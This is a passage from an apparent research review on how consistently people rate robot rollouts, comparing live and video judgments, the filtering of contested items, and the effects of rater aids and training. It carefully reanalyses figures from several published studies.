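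How often annotators side with the crowd doesn't determine how often two people agree, either. Suppose the average annotator matched the crowd's overall preference 80% of the time. If every pair of maneuvers split the crowd 80 to 20, two people picked at random would agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of pairs. But if the crowd was unanimous on 60% of pairs and evenly divided on the other 40%, they would agree 80% of the time.

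In the first case, a car company could follow the majority in every situation and mildly annoy a minority each time. In the second, 40% of the situations have no majority to follow. The vote count for each pair would show which case is closer to the truth.

The choices also depended on more than safety, since a driver who moves at walking pace is unlikely to crash but is still frustrating. People may agree that both maneuvers are safe but disagree about which one wastes less time.

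*Safety-Oriented Trajectory Ranking from BEV Perception Outputs* (2026) describes a smaller survey in which 21 people compared two driving paths in each of seven scenarios. They watched simplified overhead animations and used their own judgment. With 21 votes per scenario, the split has to reach about 16 to 5 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The animations also leave out some evidence about risk, such as whether a pedestrian has noticed the car.

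### What happens when researchers remove contested items

Several of these projects discard the items on which people disagree. Their rules vary a lot:

| Dataset | Rule for keeping an item | Items kept |
|---|---|---|
| Jindal and colleagues, text | Raters didn't have low consensus | 319 |
| Jindal and colleagues, videos | At least 60% consensus, and similar intervention times | 287 |
| Jindal and colleagues, images | At least 80% consensus | 164 |
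| Cui and colleagues | Experts kept or corrected the item on review | 1,632 of 1,697 |
| Che and colleagues | Strong consensus among four annotators | More than 16,000 |

A 60% agreement threshold is a weak test with five raters, because it requires only three matching votes. A yes-or-no question always gets at least three votes for one answer, so every video would meet the threshold. On a question with four options, five people answering at random would reach three matching votes about 41% of the time.

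Che and colleagues report more than 100,000 human judgments. If these were all judgments of actions, with four per action, they would cover more than 25,000 actions, and roughly a third of those actions would have been excluded. This is a rough guess, because the totals are rounded and may include other kinds of annotation. Readers would learn more about human disagreement from a published count of the excluded actions than from the remaining labels.

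There is a good argument for removing items on which people have no clear preference. *DriveJudge* (2026) drops such pairs of driving paths from an earlier dataset. In a typical example, the car creeps forward in one path and stays still in the other, and both are safe. Forcing people to choose produces a meaningless label, and a program shouldn't lose points for disagreeing with it.

But as with forced choices between rollouts, the votes alone can't show whether the raters were indifferent or disagreed. If half of them think the robot is about to hurt someone, discarding the item removes one of the cases where the robot most needs to be careful.

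Filtering out contested actions also makes raters look more reliable than they are. Suppose five people judge 100 actions as safe or unsafe. They all agree on 60 and vote at random on the other 40, so any two raters agree on about 80% of the actions on average. If the researchers keep only actions with at least four matching votes, about 15 of the 40 contested ones will pass by chance, and average agreement on the remaining 75 will be about 93%. The dataset looks very reliable, but a fifth of its labels are for contested actions, and five new raters would probably reverse about half of those.

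### Whether the person nearby felt safe

The best judges of felt safety are people who were next to the robot. In *Comparing Subjective Perceptions of Robot-to-Human Handover Trajectories* (Calvert, Tran and colleagues, 2022), a robot arm handed a water bottle, a vitamin bottle and a cube to 32 participants. Each participant received every object with each of four reaching motions, which differed in the gripper's path. After each motion, participants rated statements from 1 to 7, including "I felt safe during the handover".

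| Motion | "I felt safe": average | Standard deviation | "I was comfortable": average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elliptical | 6.44 | 0.76 | 6.28 | 0.73 |
| Decoupled minimum jerk | 6.44 | 0.91 | 5.97 | 1.18 |
| Minimum jerk | 6.53 | 0.67 | 6.31 | 0.59 |
| Slanted decoupled minimum jerk | 6.59 | 0.67 | 6.16 | 0.77 |

The researchers found no significant difference between the motions on any statement, and many participants said they couldn't tell the motions apart. This is unsurprising. The arm took four seconds to reach out, whereas a handover between people takes about 1.2 seconds. The participants were 19 to 28 years old, were in a supervised laboratory and had already done three practice handovers. Most gave scores near the top of the scale, which left little room for one motion to score higher than another. A faster arm, a cup of hot coffee or older participants might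 produce different results.

The averages don't fully show how much people differed. Average comfort with two of the motions differed by only a third of a point (5.97 and 6.31), but the standard deviation was twice as large for one as for the other. At least a few people must have been noticeably less comfortable than the rest.

Even with the standard deviation, an average doesn't show whether anyone felt unsafe. The second motion in the table has an average safety rating of 6.44 and a standard deviation of 0.91. Those figures could have come from 23 people answering 7 and nine answering 5, or from 20 people answering 7, eight answering 6, three answering 5 and one answering 3. Everybody would have felt at least fairly safe in the first case, but in the second, one person in 32 would have felt somewhat unsafe while a robot handed over a plastic bottle, which a company planning to sell thousands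 of these robots would want to know.

Each participant was reporting on a different experience, so a 3 and a 7 can both be accurate. Treating this spread as poor agreement and averaging it away would be a mistake, although some of it may come from differences in how leniently people rate. Most participants could hardly tell the four motions apart, so their four safety ratings are close to repeat measurements. If the same few people gave low scores all four times, the differences between people are probably stable, and a robot could slow down for those who want it to.

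## Experiments comparing live robots with video

Most raters in the panels and comparisons above watched recordings, many of which showed simulated robots. People who own a robot will watch it from across the room or take a cup from its gripper, and they may judge it differently from a panel in front of a screen.

Video could change judgments in three ways. It could raise or lower the average scores, change which rollout people prefer, or change how far people agree with each other. Here is how three raters might score two rollouts in each case:

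| | Rollout A | Average | Rollout B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live scores | 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 3, 3, 3 | 3 |
| Video raises the averages | 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 4, 4, 4 | 4 |
| Video changes the preference | 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 4, 4, 4 | 4 |
| Video reduces agreement | 2, 5, 5 | 4 | 3, 4, 2 | 3 |

In the last row, the averages match the live averages and A still wins, but one of the three raters now prefers B. Someone who compared only the averages would conclude that video makes no difference.

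Nearly all the published experiments compare averages, and a few compare preferences. None found so far measures whether people agree more or less about a robot handling objects when they watch it live rather than on video. Some of the experiments include enough detail to work out part of the answer.

### When the same people see both versions

*Comparing Human Robot Interaction Scenarios Using Live and Video Based Methods*, by Woods, Walters and colleagues, describes a 2006 experiment at the University of Hertfordshire in which a wheeled robot brought a TV remote control to 15 seated people. The robot approached from the front, the left or the right. Each person also watched a film of the same approaches with an actor in the chair, and about half saw the film first. They then said which approach they liked most and least, and what they thought of the robot's speed and stopping distance.

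The published percentages are detailed enough to calculate kappa, which here measures how well people agreed with themselves:

| Question | Same answer live and on video | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the speed right? | 13 of 15 (87%) | 47% | 0.75 |
| Least preferred approach | 11 of 13 (85%) | 74% | 0.41 |
| Most preferred approach | 8 of 14 (57%) | 44% | 0.24 |

Most people disliked the approach from the front, so high agreement on that question was likely anyway. This makes the 85% weaker evidence than the 87%, though the two figures are close.

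Six of 14 people changed their favorite approach between live and video, but the changes canceled out. Two switched from left to right and two from right to left, while one switched from front to left and one from left to front. Both live and on video, the totals were one vote for the front, six for the left and seven for the right. Woods and colleagues found no significant difference with a McNemar-Bowker test, but this test checks whether more people switch in one direction than in the other, so it couldn't have found a difference with switches this evenly balanced.

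So the video reproduced the group's preferences exactly, but it poorly predicted what any one person would choose with the robot in the room. Video may not be the cause. The researchers suspect that people had no strong preference between left and right. If so, some might also have changed their answer after a second live trial. The robot made each approach twice in each version, but people filled in the questionnaire only at the end, so this can't be checked.

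Between 60% and 80% of people gave the same answer about stopping distance live and on video, depending on the robot's direction of approach. Distance is hard to judge on a screen, which may explain some of the mismatches. The live robot also stopped anywhere from about 35 to 65 centimeters away, while everyone saw the same video, so someone who answered "too close" live and "about right" on video could have been correct both times.

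The Hertfordshire group then ran a larger study with 42 people in a rented apartment. The robot brought a snack to a person sitting at a table, sitting in the open, standing in the open or standing against a wall. Each person experienced two of these situations, both live and on video. People at the table were most comfortable when the robot came from the front left or front right, and least comfortable when it came from behind. People standing against the wall liked the frontal approach least. Both results held live and on video, and average comfort did not differ significantly between the two formats.

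The exceptions mostly concerned efficiency. At the table, people rated one of the rear approaches as more efficient live than on film. They also rated the frontal approaches as more efficient than the rear ones on film, but showed no significant preference live. The camera angle may explain these differences. The film showed the robot setting off from an outside view and switched to the seated person's view only for the final stretch, so viewers saw the start of the rear approaches, which live participants couldn't see. The differences may also be due to chance, because comparing two kinds of rating for five directions gives ten opportunities for a significant difference.

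People's live and video ratings were also correlated for most directions. This is better evidence than equal averages, because it means that people who were comfortable with the live robot tended to be comfortable with the filmed one. Part of the correlation probably comes from leniency, though, since a person who gives everything a 5 will do so in both versions. People also saw both versions in one visit, so they could remember their earlier answers.

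### Watching an encounter and taking part in it

An experiment that compares people who interact with a live robot with people who watch a video changes both whether the person is in the room and whether the person is involved. When a robot hands a mug of coffee to one guest while another watches from across the table, both guests are in the room, but only the first feels how firmly the gripper holds the mug and when it lets go, and only the first risks a burned hand. The second may have a better view of the robot's elbow swinging toward a lamp.

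Taking part in an interaction may reverse people's preferences. Law et al. describe a study by Torrey and colleagues in which people watched a video of a robot giving instructions and found it more likable when it hedged its commands. When researchers tried to replicate this, observers again preferred the hedging robot, but people who dealt with the robot in person preferred a direct one. Hedging may sound polite to observers but annoy people trying to follow the instructions. The difference could also come from being in the room with the robot, because the people who took part were also the ones who were there in person.

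*Influence of Simulation and Interactivity on Human Perceptions of a Robot* (Tsoi, Sterneck and colleagues, 2024) compared interacting with a robot to watching a recording of the interaction, for both a real robot and a simulated one. The researchers divided 160 people into four equal groups. One group walked around a laboratory with a wheeled robot, and another steered an avatar through a simulated copy of the room. The other two groups watched recordings of those encounters from the participant's point of view. In one task people followed the robot along a path, and in another the robot led them to a series of artworks.

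For the real robot, the average ratings on scales from 1 to 7 were:

| | Took part | Watched a recording |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's competence, path task | 4.65 | 5.05 |
| Robot's competence, art task | 5.59 | 5.29 (calculated) |
| Discomfort, art task | 2.06 | 1.71 |
| Effort required of the person | 1.98 | 3.05 |

In the path task, people who watched rated the robot as more competent than those who took part did, a difference of borderline statistical significance. In the art task, those who took part gave the higher ratings. That difference was not significant for the real robot alone, but it was when the researchers combined the real and simulated versions (5.56 for taking part and 5.20 for watching). A lab therefore couldn't correct its video scores by adding or subtracting a fixed amount. The differences in competence ratings were small, at around a fifth of a standard deviation.

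The researchers found no significant effects on discomfort. People who watched the art task on video reported less discomfort, as one would expect if video dulls the sense of risk, but with a p-value of 0.06 the difference could easily be due to chance. The low ratings in both groups suggest that the robot gave people little to fear, so a robot arm carrying a knife would be a better test.

Watching a recording of the real robot took more effort than walking around with it. Participants also found the simulated versions more mentally demanding than the real ones (3.15 versus 2.45) and more frustrating (2.21 versus 1.68). This is a concern for panels that score hundreds of videos of simulated robots, since tired people probably make more mistakes.

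Tsoi and colleagues recruited the people who met the real robot through flyers and word of mouth, and everybody else through Prolific, an online platform. So the two columns in the table may differ partly because the groups contained different kinds of people. Viewers also couldn't hear the robot's motors, because the recordings had captions but no sound.

The experiment could still provide some evidence about agreement, because the researchers matched each viewer with one participant and both judged the same encounter. If viewers and participants agreed, encounters that impressed the participants would also tend to impress the viewers. The researchers' statistical model includes a term for the shared encounter, but they don't report its size.

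In *User Responses to a Humanoid Robot Observed in Real Life, Virtual Reality* (Mara, Stein and colleagues, 2021), 120 people watched a scripted conversation of about four minutes between an actor and Roboy, a child-sized humanoid robot. Some sat in the room, while others watched on an ordinary screen, on a 3D screen or through a virtual-reality headset. The cameras stood where a live viewer would have been, so the groups had nearly the same view.

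Being in the room made the scene feel more immediate. On a scale from 1 to 7, immediacy averaged 4.88 live, 4.48 in virtual reality, 3.86 on a 3D screen and 3.43 on an ordinary screen. But the groups didn't differ significantly in how eerie or likable they found the robot, or in whether they would buy one. People who saw the robot live rated it as more humanlike than those who saw it in virtual reality (3.53 against 2.91), but not significantly more so than those who saw it on either screen.

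This suggests that people can feel much closer to a robot without changing their opinion of it. But the experiment was too small to rule out modest changes. It had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if some of the groups differed by at least 0.6 standard deviations, about three times the differences in competence that Tsoi and colleagues found. The robot also only talked, so the onlookers had no grasp, spill or collision to judge.

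Everybody in a group saw practically the same performance, so the spread of their scores is a rough measure of disagreement. For human likeness, the standard deviation was 0.93 live and 1.00 on the ordinary screen. People apparently disagreed about as much in the room as in front of a screen, although with 30 people per group, one variance would have to be about double the other for the difference to be distinguishable from chance. These standard deviations can't be converted to an ICC, because an ICC also depends on how much rollouts differ from each other, and Mara and colleagues used only one performance.

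In *Virtual reality check*, Plomin, Schweidler and Oehme (2023) tested whether participants need a physical robot. The study, from Fraunhofer FOKUS and a Berlin consulting firm, had a robot guide 30 people around a small art gallery. Ten were in a real room, ten wore a virtual-reality headset and ten used a gamepad to move through a gallery on a screen. Nobody watched a recording, so the study compares only ways of taking part.

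The groups reported similar trust and engagement, but this is very weak evidence that the three methods are equivalent. If the true differences were as large as those observed, an experiment of this size would detect the difference in trust about 15% of the time and the difference in engagement about 27% of the time.

The distances people kept from the robot are more informative. On the way to the first painting, they followed the real robot at an average of 0.74 meters, the virtual-reality robot at 0.98 meters and the robot on the screen at 1.98 meters. By the last painting, the differences were no longer significant. The researchers had planned to treat distance as a sign of trust, but two people in the screen group said they had stayed back to fit both the robot and the painting into view. Some people in that group also needed time to get used to the gamepad. A researcher who measured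 distance only at the start could have mistaken the effects of a narrow view and an unfamiliar gamepad for distrust.

### Newer experiments with robot arms

*Unconscious and Intentional Human Motion Cues for Expressive Robot-Arm Motion Design* (Tashiro, Yonezawa and Yamazoe, 2025) examines a task closer to manipulation. Ten people watched a small arm move a board-game piece, both live and on video. They compared a slow baseline motion with six variants. Each variant changed the speed of one phase of the movement or the length of a pause in it, for example by making the arm withdraw faster after putting the piece down.

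People who watched live rated the robot as more intelligent if it paused longer before lifting the piece, and as more lifelike if it withdrew faster. Neither effect was significant on video. The researchers conclude that a robot's physical presence amplifies the impressions its motion makes.

The statistics don't support much confidence in this. People gave seven ratings for each of six variants, which makes 42 comparisons with the baseline per version. If the variants made no difference at all, about four of those comparisons would have a p-value below 0.1 by chance, and about two would be below 0.05. Tashiro and colleagues report five below 0.1 and two below 0.05 for the live robot, and three and one for the video. They also don't test the live effects against the video effects directly. An effect can be significant in one version and not in the other even if it's about the same size in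 both.

In *A Video-Based Crowdsourcing Study on User Perceptions of Physically Assistive Robots* (Li and Seifi, 2025), a robot arm wiped 16 people's forearms with a sponge, pulled a blanket off their legs and drew a sleeve up their arm. After each task, they watched videos of it from different camera angles, with and without sound, and rated how similar each video felt to the real experience. The average ratings were all between 7 and 9 on a nine-point scale, even though touch should be the hardest thing for a video to convey.

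These ratings are surprisingly high, but the participants had just felt the sponge and could have filled in from memory what the video left out, which someone who has never been near the robot could not do. The ratings also measure how well a video matches an experience, not whether two people would agree about the quality of the wiping.

The researchers then showed videos of the tasks to 110 people online. These viewers rated the robot as more discomforting when it wiped at 3 centimeters per second (2.96) than at 30 (2.53). The result was surprising, since the researchers had chosen the slow speed partly because earlier studies found stroking at that speed the most pleasant. A damp sponge may feel different from a caress, or slow wiping may look worse than it feels. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because the people in the laboratory felt only the slow version.

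People may also judge real footage differently from simulated footage. In *Investigating Human Perceptions of Robot Capabilities in Remote Human-Robot Team Tasks*, Canning, Donahue and Scheutz had 24 people steer two wheeled robots at the same time through the robots' cameras. Participants weren't told that one robot was real and the other was a simulation with the same abilities. The robots' task performance did not differ significantly, yet people rated the real one as more useful (4.51 against 3.38 on a nine-point scale) and more collaborative (4.76 against 3.53).

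The effect is large for two nearly identical pictures, but the layout may have contributed to it, because the real robot's picture was always on top and people always rated that robot first. If the effect is genuine, panels may score simulated rollouts more strictly than real ones, though this doesn't show whether they would agree less.

### What each way of watching hides

A gripper squeezing a cup gently can look much like one squeezing it hard, until the cup buckles. A bystander can't feel the force but may hear the plastic creak. Reviewers of simulated videos, such as those who may have missed light contacts in the safety tests, can neither feel nor hear the contact.

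Sound is the easiest of these losses to fix. Twelve of the 16 participants in Li and Seifi's laboratory study preferred videos with the robot's noise, although sound made no significant difference to the similarity ratings. Listeners may notice a hard knock or a straining motor that they can't see in the picture. Released robot data don't always include sound. The description of *ArmnetBench v0.1* lists three camera views and the robot's movements for every rollout, but no audio.

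Depth is harder to recover because a gripper passing behind a glass can look the same to a single camera as one touching it. A second camera at a right angle helps, and in principle so does a 3D picture. Mara and colleagues found no significant difference in immediacy between their 3D and ordinary screens, but they didn't ask participants to judge distances.

A remote viewer is also in no danger. This may help them judge more calmly and accurately whether a swinging arm would have hit somebody, but it makes them a poor substitute for a person who had to stand near the robot.

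A live judge, however, sees each attempt only once. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026), a comparison of policies on a low-cost arm, the researchers checked 28 attempts whose recordings contradicted the scoring sheet or cast doubt on it, and changed the results of 27. Sixteen successes became failures, six failures became successes, and five failures moved to a different category. In six of the 16 false successes, the robot was still holding the ball at the 30-second limit, which is easy to misjudge without a clock on the screen.

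In four others, the arm had never moved, and it's unlikely that anyone watching thought it had succeeded. Ten of the 27 changes corrected slips such as entering a result one row too low, so a live judge can see the rollout correctly and still record the wrong label. The researchers checked only suspicious cases, so the 27 changes can't be used to calculate an error rate for live scoring.

In the *PhAIL* benchmark (2026), operators counted the items a real robot handled, and a program checked their counts. The two counts matched in 573 of 995 attempts (58%), and one annotator reviewed the other 422. This low figure doesn't show how well live and remote judges agree, because it compares a person with a program. Comparing the annotator's counts with the operators' would be more useful, although the 422 attempts are the messier ones, with drops and partial successes. The developers plan to replace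 the manual review with sensors that weigh the bins, which would verify the count but not measure how well the robot handled the items.

An on-site rater may well see less of a rollout than a remote rater who watches the whole video. In *ArmnetBench v0.1*, one operator supervised three robots at once and spent an estimated ten seconds resetting and scoring each rollout.

Live judges also stand in different places, so they may disagree because they saw different things. One might see a cup touch a glass while another sees only the back of the gripper. Remote raters all watch the same video, so a misleading camera angle could increase their agreement but make their ratings less accurate.

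### The missing experiment

A good test would have one group score rollouts beside the robot and another score recordings of the same rollouts. This is hard to arrange because running the policy again would produce a different rollout, so a lab that wants five live ratings of one rollout needs five people in the room at the same time.

Recruiting both groups from the same pool and assigning people at random would avoid the problem Tsoi and colleagues had. The on-site raters should swap positions between rollouts, score on their own devices to avoid row errors, and not share their reactions. Nobody should know which policy is running.

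The remote raters should be split into two groups. One would watch each recording once, with sound and from a single angle, much as a person in the room would see it. The other would have footage from every camera and could replay it or slow it down. If only the second group agreed with each other more than the live raters did, the extra viewing tools would be the likely reason. If both groups did, the shared viewpoint or the calmer setting would be a better explanation.

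A single reliability figure for everything would hide the most interesting differences, so each judgment needs its own result:

| Judgment | What raters record | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | Success or failure | Agreement on successes and on failures separately |
| Execution quality | A score from 1 to 5 | ICC(2,1) for successful rollouts alone, and rater error in points |
| Unwanted contact | Whether and when it happened | Agreement within each group, and accuracy against a force sensor |
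| Felt safety | The recipient's own rating, and everyone else's guess at it | How closely the guesses match the recipient's rating |

About 100 successful rollouts would be a reasonable minimum for measuring execution quality. If single-rater reliability were 0.58, as in the panel of Genua and colleagues, 100 rollouts and five raters per group would give a margin of error of roughly 0.09 on each ICC. A difference of less than about 0.12 between the groups' ICCs would then be hard to distinguish from chance. The real margins would be somewhat wider, because five raters are a small sample.

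Live and remote raters could also be equally reliable but respond to different things, which the correlation between their average scores would show. With a single-rater reliability of 0.58, the average of five raters has a reliability of 0.87, so two such averages should correlate at about 0.87 if both groups are judging the same qualities. If the correlation were only 0.70, dividing it by 0.87 would give 0.80, an estimate of the correlation without rater noise. A value clearly below 1 would mean that the two groups care about or see different things.

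Some of the on-site raters should also score recordings of the same rollouts a few weeks later, and some remote raters should score their videos twice. People change their minds even when nothing else changes, and the Hertfordshire pilot couldn't separate that from the effect of video. If the remote raters' two sets of scores match much more closely than the on-site raters' live and video scores, the switch to video probably explains the difference.

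Surgical training offers a parallel, because examiners can score the same operation live and later from a recording. However, they are judging a person, and an examiner in the operating room may know the trainee and notice nerves or requests for help, which can influence the skill score. Close agreement between live and video scores in surgery would be encouraging, but it wouldn't show that people judge a robot's grip or its distance from a child as well on video as in person.

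Existing recordings could supply part of the answer at much lower cost. Suppose two remote judges watched videos of the pairs of runs that evaluators in Atreya and colleagues' study had compared in person. Suppose also that the remote judges agreed with each other on 80% of the pairs, but with the on-site evaluator on only 65%. The gap would suggest that the on-site evaluators saw something the videos don't show. But it could also arise because those evaluators were roboticists who had written the instructions themselves, so the remote judges should have a similar background. Each pair had only one on-site evaluator, so the comparison can't show how much on-site judges agree with each other.

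The on-site labels in *ArmnetBench v0.1* are another candidate, since a remote panel could score its 2,518 policy rollouts without new robot time. But the researchers trimmed the successful and suboptimal recordings at the moment of completion. An observant rater would soon realize that an abrupt ending means success, so the panel would need untrimmed recordings. *Event2Reward* has a related problem with some of its material from another project, in which the researchers compressed long motionless stretches of successful rollouts. This saves annotators time but would hide how long the robot hesitated.

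## Why raters differ, and what instructions and training change

Two people can disagree about a rollout because one of them missed something or because they want different things from a robot. A slower replay may help a rater catch what they missed, but it won't resolve a difference in preferences. Lyu, Das and colleagues (2024) found signs of both causes in *FARPLS* when they interviewed 12 people about how they compare robot videos. They then tested an aid for raters on 42 other people.

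### What people look for and what they miss

The 12 interviewees compared 36 pairs of simulated videos in which a robot arm picked up a can and put it in a bin. They then watched a recording of their own session and explained their choices. All put either safety or efficiency first. Safety covered collisions, near misses and force, while efficiency included time, speed and path length. Somebody who puts safety first and one who puts efficiency first will agree about a robot that is both slow and clumsy, but they may well disagree about one that saves two seconds by brushing against another can.

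Fewer people recognized task quality as a criterion. But when explaining their choices, 11 of the 12 mentioned at least one feature that the researchers class as task quality, such as smooth movement or the angle of the can. Asking people what they value may therefore not fully show how they choose.

Their criteria also changed as they watched. One man decided early on that knocking a can over was a serious fault, because the robot probably couldn't pick it up afterwards. Then he saw the robot push a can down and grab it anyway, and he changed his priorities. The change was reasonable, but it means he might judge the same rollout differently at the start and end of a session. Others couldn't tell whether a path was long, because they didn't yet know how long the robot's paths usually were.

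People also missed things. One interviewee didn't notice a light collision between the can and the table. In the later experiment, Lyu and colleagues asked the 21 people who had worked without the aid which features they had noticed:

| Feature | People who overlooked it (of 21) |
|---|---|
| Collisions | 0 |
| Distance from the table and its edges | 2 |
| Smoothness of the path | 2 |
| Time | 6 |
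| Path length | 6 |
| Speed | 7 |
| Smoothness of the speed | 7 |
| Where the gripper held the can | 7 |
| Angle between gripper and can | 8 |
| Contact force | 14 |
| Power use | 18 |

The last two numbers are unsurprising, because a video doesn't show force or power. But the grip is visible, and a third of the group overlooked it. These people will sometimes disagree with raters who do look at the grip, and the disagreement would look like a difference in taste even if they'd all agree once somebody pointed the grip out.

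### Whether help makes people more consistent

In the experiment, each person judged 105 different pairs of videos. All the videos came from 30 successful rollouts, so they differed only in execution quality. Half the participants saw two videos side by side. The other half used FARPLS, which adds buttons that jump to collisions and other key moments, and charts that show where a rollout is unusual.

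Both groups also saw ten of their pairs a second time, without being told. Consistency, the share of these pairs that got the same label both times, averaged 0.79 without the aid and 0.89 with it.

Unaided raters contradicted themselves on about a fifth of the repeated pairs within a single session. Raters with only two options would do this if they had firm views on 58% of pairs and flipped a coin on the rest. On the same assumption, the aid would raise the share of firm views to 78%. But the scoring allows ties, so some contradictions may be small, such as a switch from "tie" to a slight preference.

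The improvement is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0046), but the charts and buttons may not be the only cause. People with the aid spent about 16 seconds on each pair, compared with 12 seconds for people without it. After each repeated pair, they also got a message praising their care or suggesting a rest, which could have made them try harder.

The order of the pairs is another problem. FARPLS started with rollouts that differ a lot, which are probably easy to judge the same way twice, while the ordinary system picked pairs at random. Each repeat was drawn at random from the pairs a person had already judged, so early pairs were more likely to be repeated. On average, about 3.5 of the ten repeats would come from the first 15 pairs. Repeating the same pairs for everyone would have avoided this.

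Raters could be confident without being consistent. The two groups rated their confidence at 4.81 and 5.29 out of 7, which isn't a significant difference, even though one group was less consistent. A lab that wants to know how reliable its raters are should therefore have them label some items more than once instead of asking how confident they are.

Ten repeats are enough to measure a group's consistency, but too few to reliably identify careless individuals. A person whose true consistency is 79% will match on six or fewer of ten pairs about one time in seven. A lab that dismissed everyone who scored that low would lose many ordinary raters.

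The experiment's results don't include a figure for agreement between people. FARPLS calculates how much people disagree about each pair, but only to help decide which pairs to show next. People can become more consistent without agreeing more. For example, someone who always prefers the faster robot and someone who always prefers the gentler one are both consistent, but they will keep disagreeing. At least five people judged each pair in the unaided group, so the data could show how often this happened.

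### Separating noise from stable differences

Repeated judgments are most useful when several people judge the same items. Suppose Ana and Ben compare 100 pairs of rollouts, and then compare the same pairs again a few weeks later. They agree with each other 70% of the time. Here are two ways that could happen:

| | Ana agrees with herself | Ben agrees with himself | Ana agrees with Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
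| Mostly noise | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Mostly stable differences | 95% | 95% | 70% |

In the first row, Ana disagrees with Ben no more often than she disagrees with herself. In the second, both have stable preferences, but they hold opposite views on about 28 of the 100 pairs. A larger panel would help only in the first case.

The general rule for a choice between two rollouts is:

average self-agreement − agreement between people = average of (a − b)²

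Here a is the probability that Ana picks the left rollout of a given pair, and b is the same probability for Ben. A square can't be negative, so on average two people can't agree with each other more than they agree with themselves. (This assumes that they don't remember their earlier answers. If they do, their self-agreement will be too high, and some noise will look like taste.)

This limits what the earlier studies can show about taste. The annotators in R2S-Eval agreed on at least 78% to 80% of same-outcome pairs. If they were only as consistent as the unaided raters of Lyu and colleagues, who repeated 79% of their choices, nearly all their disagreements were noise, but if they would have repeated 95%, most were real differences in taste. The two studies used different videos, so the 79% may not apply to R2S-Eval, but showing its annotators a few dozen pairs twice would have settled the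 question.

*RobotEQ 3.0* (Zhang, Che and colleagues, 2026) is a study of individual preferences. Ten people looked at 1,800 scenes and chose one or more of five possible robot actions they preferred in each. Each person answered 20 of the scenes twice, with the repeats unmarked. The researchers use the repeats to give more weight to people whose answers were consistent.

The F-score used to compare two sets of choices is twice the number of shared choices divided by the total number of choices in both sets. Identical sets score 1, and sets with nothing in common score 0. People picked 2.24 actions per scene on average, so two people choosing at random would score about 0.45. An F-score of 0.6 between two people would be only about 0.15 above chance.

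Zhang and colleagues conclude that preferences are highly individual. However, they kept only the ten of their 20 recruits whose questionnaire answers differed most, which probably made the differences larger than in an ordinary group. The task also differs greatly from judging execution quality, because nobody watched a robot carry out any of the actions.

If differences between people are stable, knowing something about a person should help predict that person's choices. All 18 AI models in the study scored 2 to 17 points higher, out of 100, when they received part or all of a person's questionnaire profile. But the scoring makes these gains hard to interpret. Half of the score is the F-score, and the other half rewards picking at least one action that the person chose. A program that ticked all five actions every time would get at least about 77 points, more than the best model's 74.8.

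The profiles may therefore have helped partly by making the models select more actions. In the researchers' example, the model predicts one action without a profile and three with it. The researchers also report the best profile setting for each person and model, chosen after seeing the results, which makes the gains look larger.

Even a stable difference between raters can come from what they notice rather than from their taste. Someone who never looks at the robot's grip will ignore it both times they watch a video, and so will seem not to mind a bad grip. Repeating the video can't reveal this, so somebody has to point out the grip and ask whether it changes the verdict.

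### How much agreement rises with training

In *RoboJudge*, Ma, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained 20 graduate-level annotators to score AI-generated videos of robots and human hands doing tasks. The annotators gave each video one score from 1 to 5 for physical plausibility and another for following the instruction. In each of four practice rounds, reviewers checked the annotators' scores against the written rubric and gave feedback on disagreements.

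| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same score | 32.8% | 39.0% | 38.3% | 52.9% |
| Within one point | 76.2% | 78.1% | 81.2% | 92.1% |
| Average difference in points | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.58 |

In the first round, annotators were within one point of each other 76.2% of the time. Two people who picked 2, 3 or 4 at random would be that close 78% of the time and would give the same score 33% of the time. The annotators probably weren't guessing, but the agreement percentages can't rule it out because they aren't corrected for chance.

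A rough correction is possible because the finished benchmark includes the error of a program that scores at random. That error implies that the human scores had a standard deviation of about 1.2. If the practice scores were equally spread out, Krippendorff's alpha rose from about 0.4 to 0.7, a substantial improvement, although Krippendorff would still allow only tentative conclusions at 0.7.

It's less clear that the feedback caused the improvement. Nearly three quarters of the rise in exact agreement came in the last round, which could mean that raters took a while to absorb the lessons or that the last set of practice videos was easier. No comparison group scored the same videos without feedback, so we also can't tell how much of the improvement came from practice alone.

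For *RoboGaze* (2026), seven annotators marked every visible failure in 914 generated robot videos. They first completed four hours of training on the rubric, a calibration exercise with 30 clips and a review by a senior colleague. The researchers made three of them senior annotators because their agreement in the calibration exercise had a kappa above 0.78.

After training, two annotators agreed on whether a clip contained a failure with a kappa of 0.74. Kappa was 0.77 for clips of up to 15 seconds and 0.63 for clips longer than 80 seconds. It also ranged from 0.81 for failures to follow the instruction down to 0.58 for problems with visual quality. The annotators and their training were the same throughout, so agreement evidently still depends a lot on the video and the question. These figures don't show how much the training helped, because they were all measured after it.

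The three senior annotators, who had to meet a threshold for agreement, also labeled the 180 clips that the researchers use to measure how well humans agree. Choosing annotators because they agree will give a higher agreement figure than choosing them at random, even if the training taught them nothing.

### Whether training improves perception or passes on priorities

Agreement can rise because raters have learned to see more, or because they have learned the rubric writer's priorities. Both of these projects include examples of the second. In Ma and colleagues' rubric, a robot that does the wrong task can still get full marks for physical plausibility if everything moves realistically. An untrained rater might well deduct points for the wrong task. Once all the raters know the rule, they agree more, even though they notice nothing new in the video.

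The annotators for *RoboGaze* noticed 73 failures that they left unresolved because they couldn't fit them into any of the rubric's 30 types. Senior reviewers found that 52 of these did belong to an existing type after applying written rules for telling similar types apart, such as a failed grasp and a grasp with no visible support.

These conventions are mostly harmless. Rubric rules that determine how bad a fault is, such as Valle and colleagues' rule about which way an object must face, are a bigger problem.

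In a further check for *RoboGaze*, annotators who hadn't seen the rubric described the failures in 40 clips in their own words. Of their 96 descriptions, 92 matched at least one of the rubric's 30 types, so the rubric mostly lists faults that people notice anyway. But the check didn't measure how serious people thought each fault was, so the rubric could still rank them in an order that few people share.

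Some experiments could separate the two explanations:

| Test | If raters learn to see more | If raters learn the author's priorities |
|---|---|---|
| Compare reports of contact with a force sensor before and after training | Accuracy improves | Accuracy stays the same |
| Show untrained raters the events they missed | Their scores move toward those of trained raters | Their scores stay the same |
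| Train two groups on rubrics with opposite priorities | The groups agree with each other | Each group agrees only within itself |

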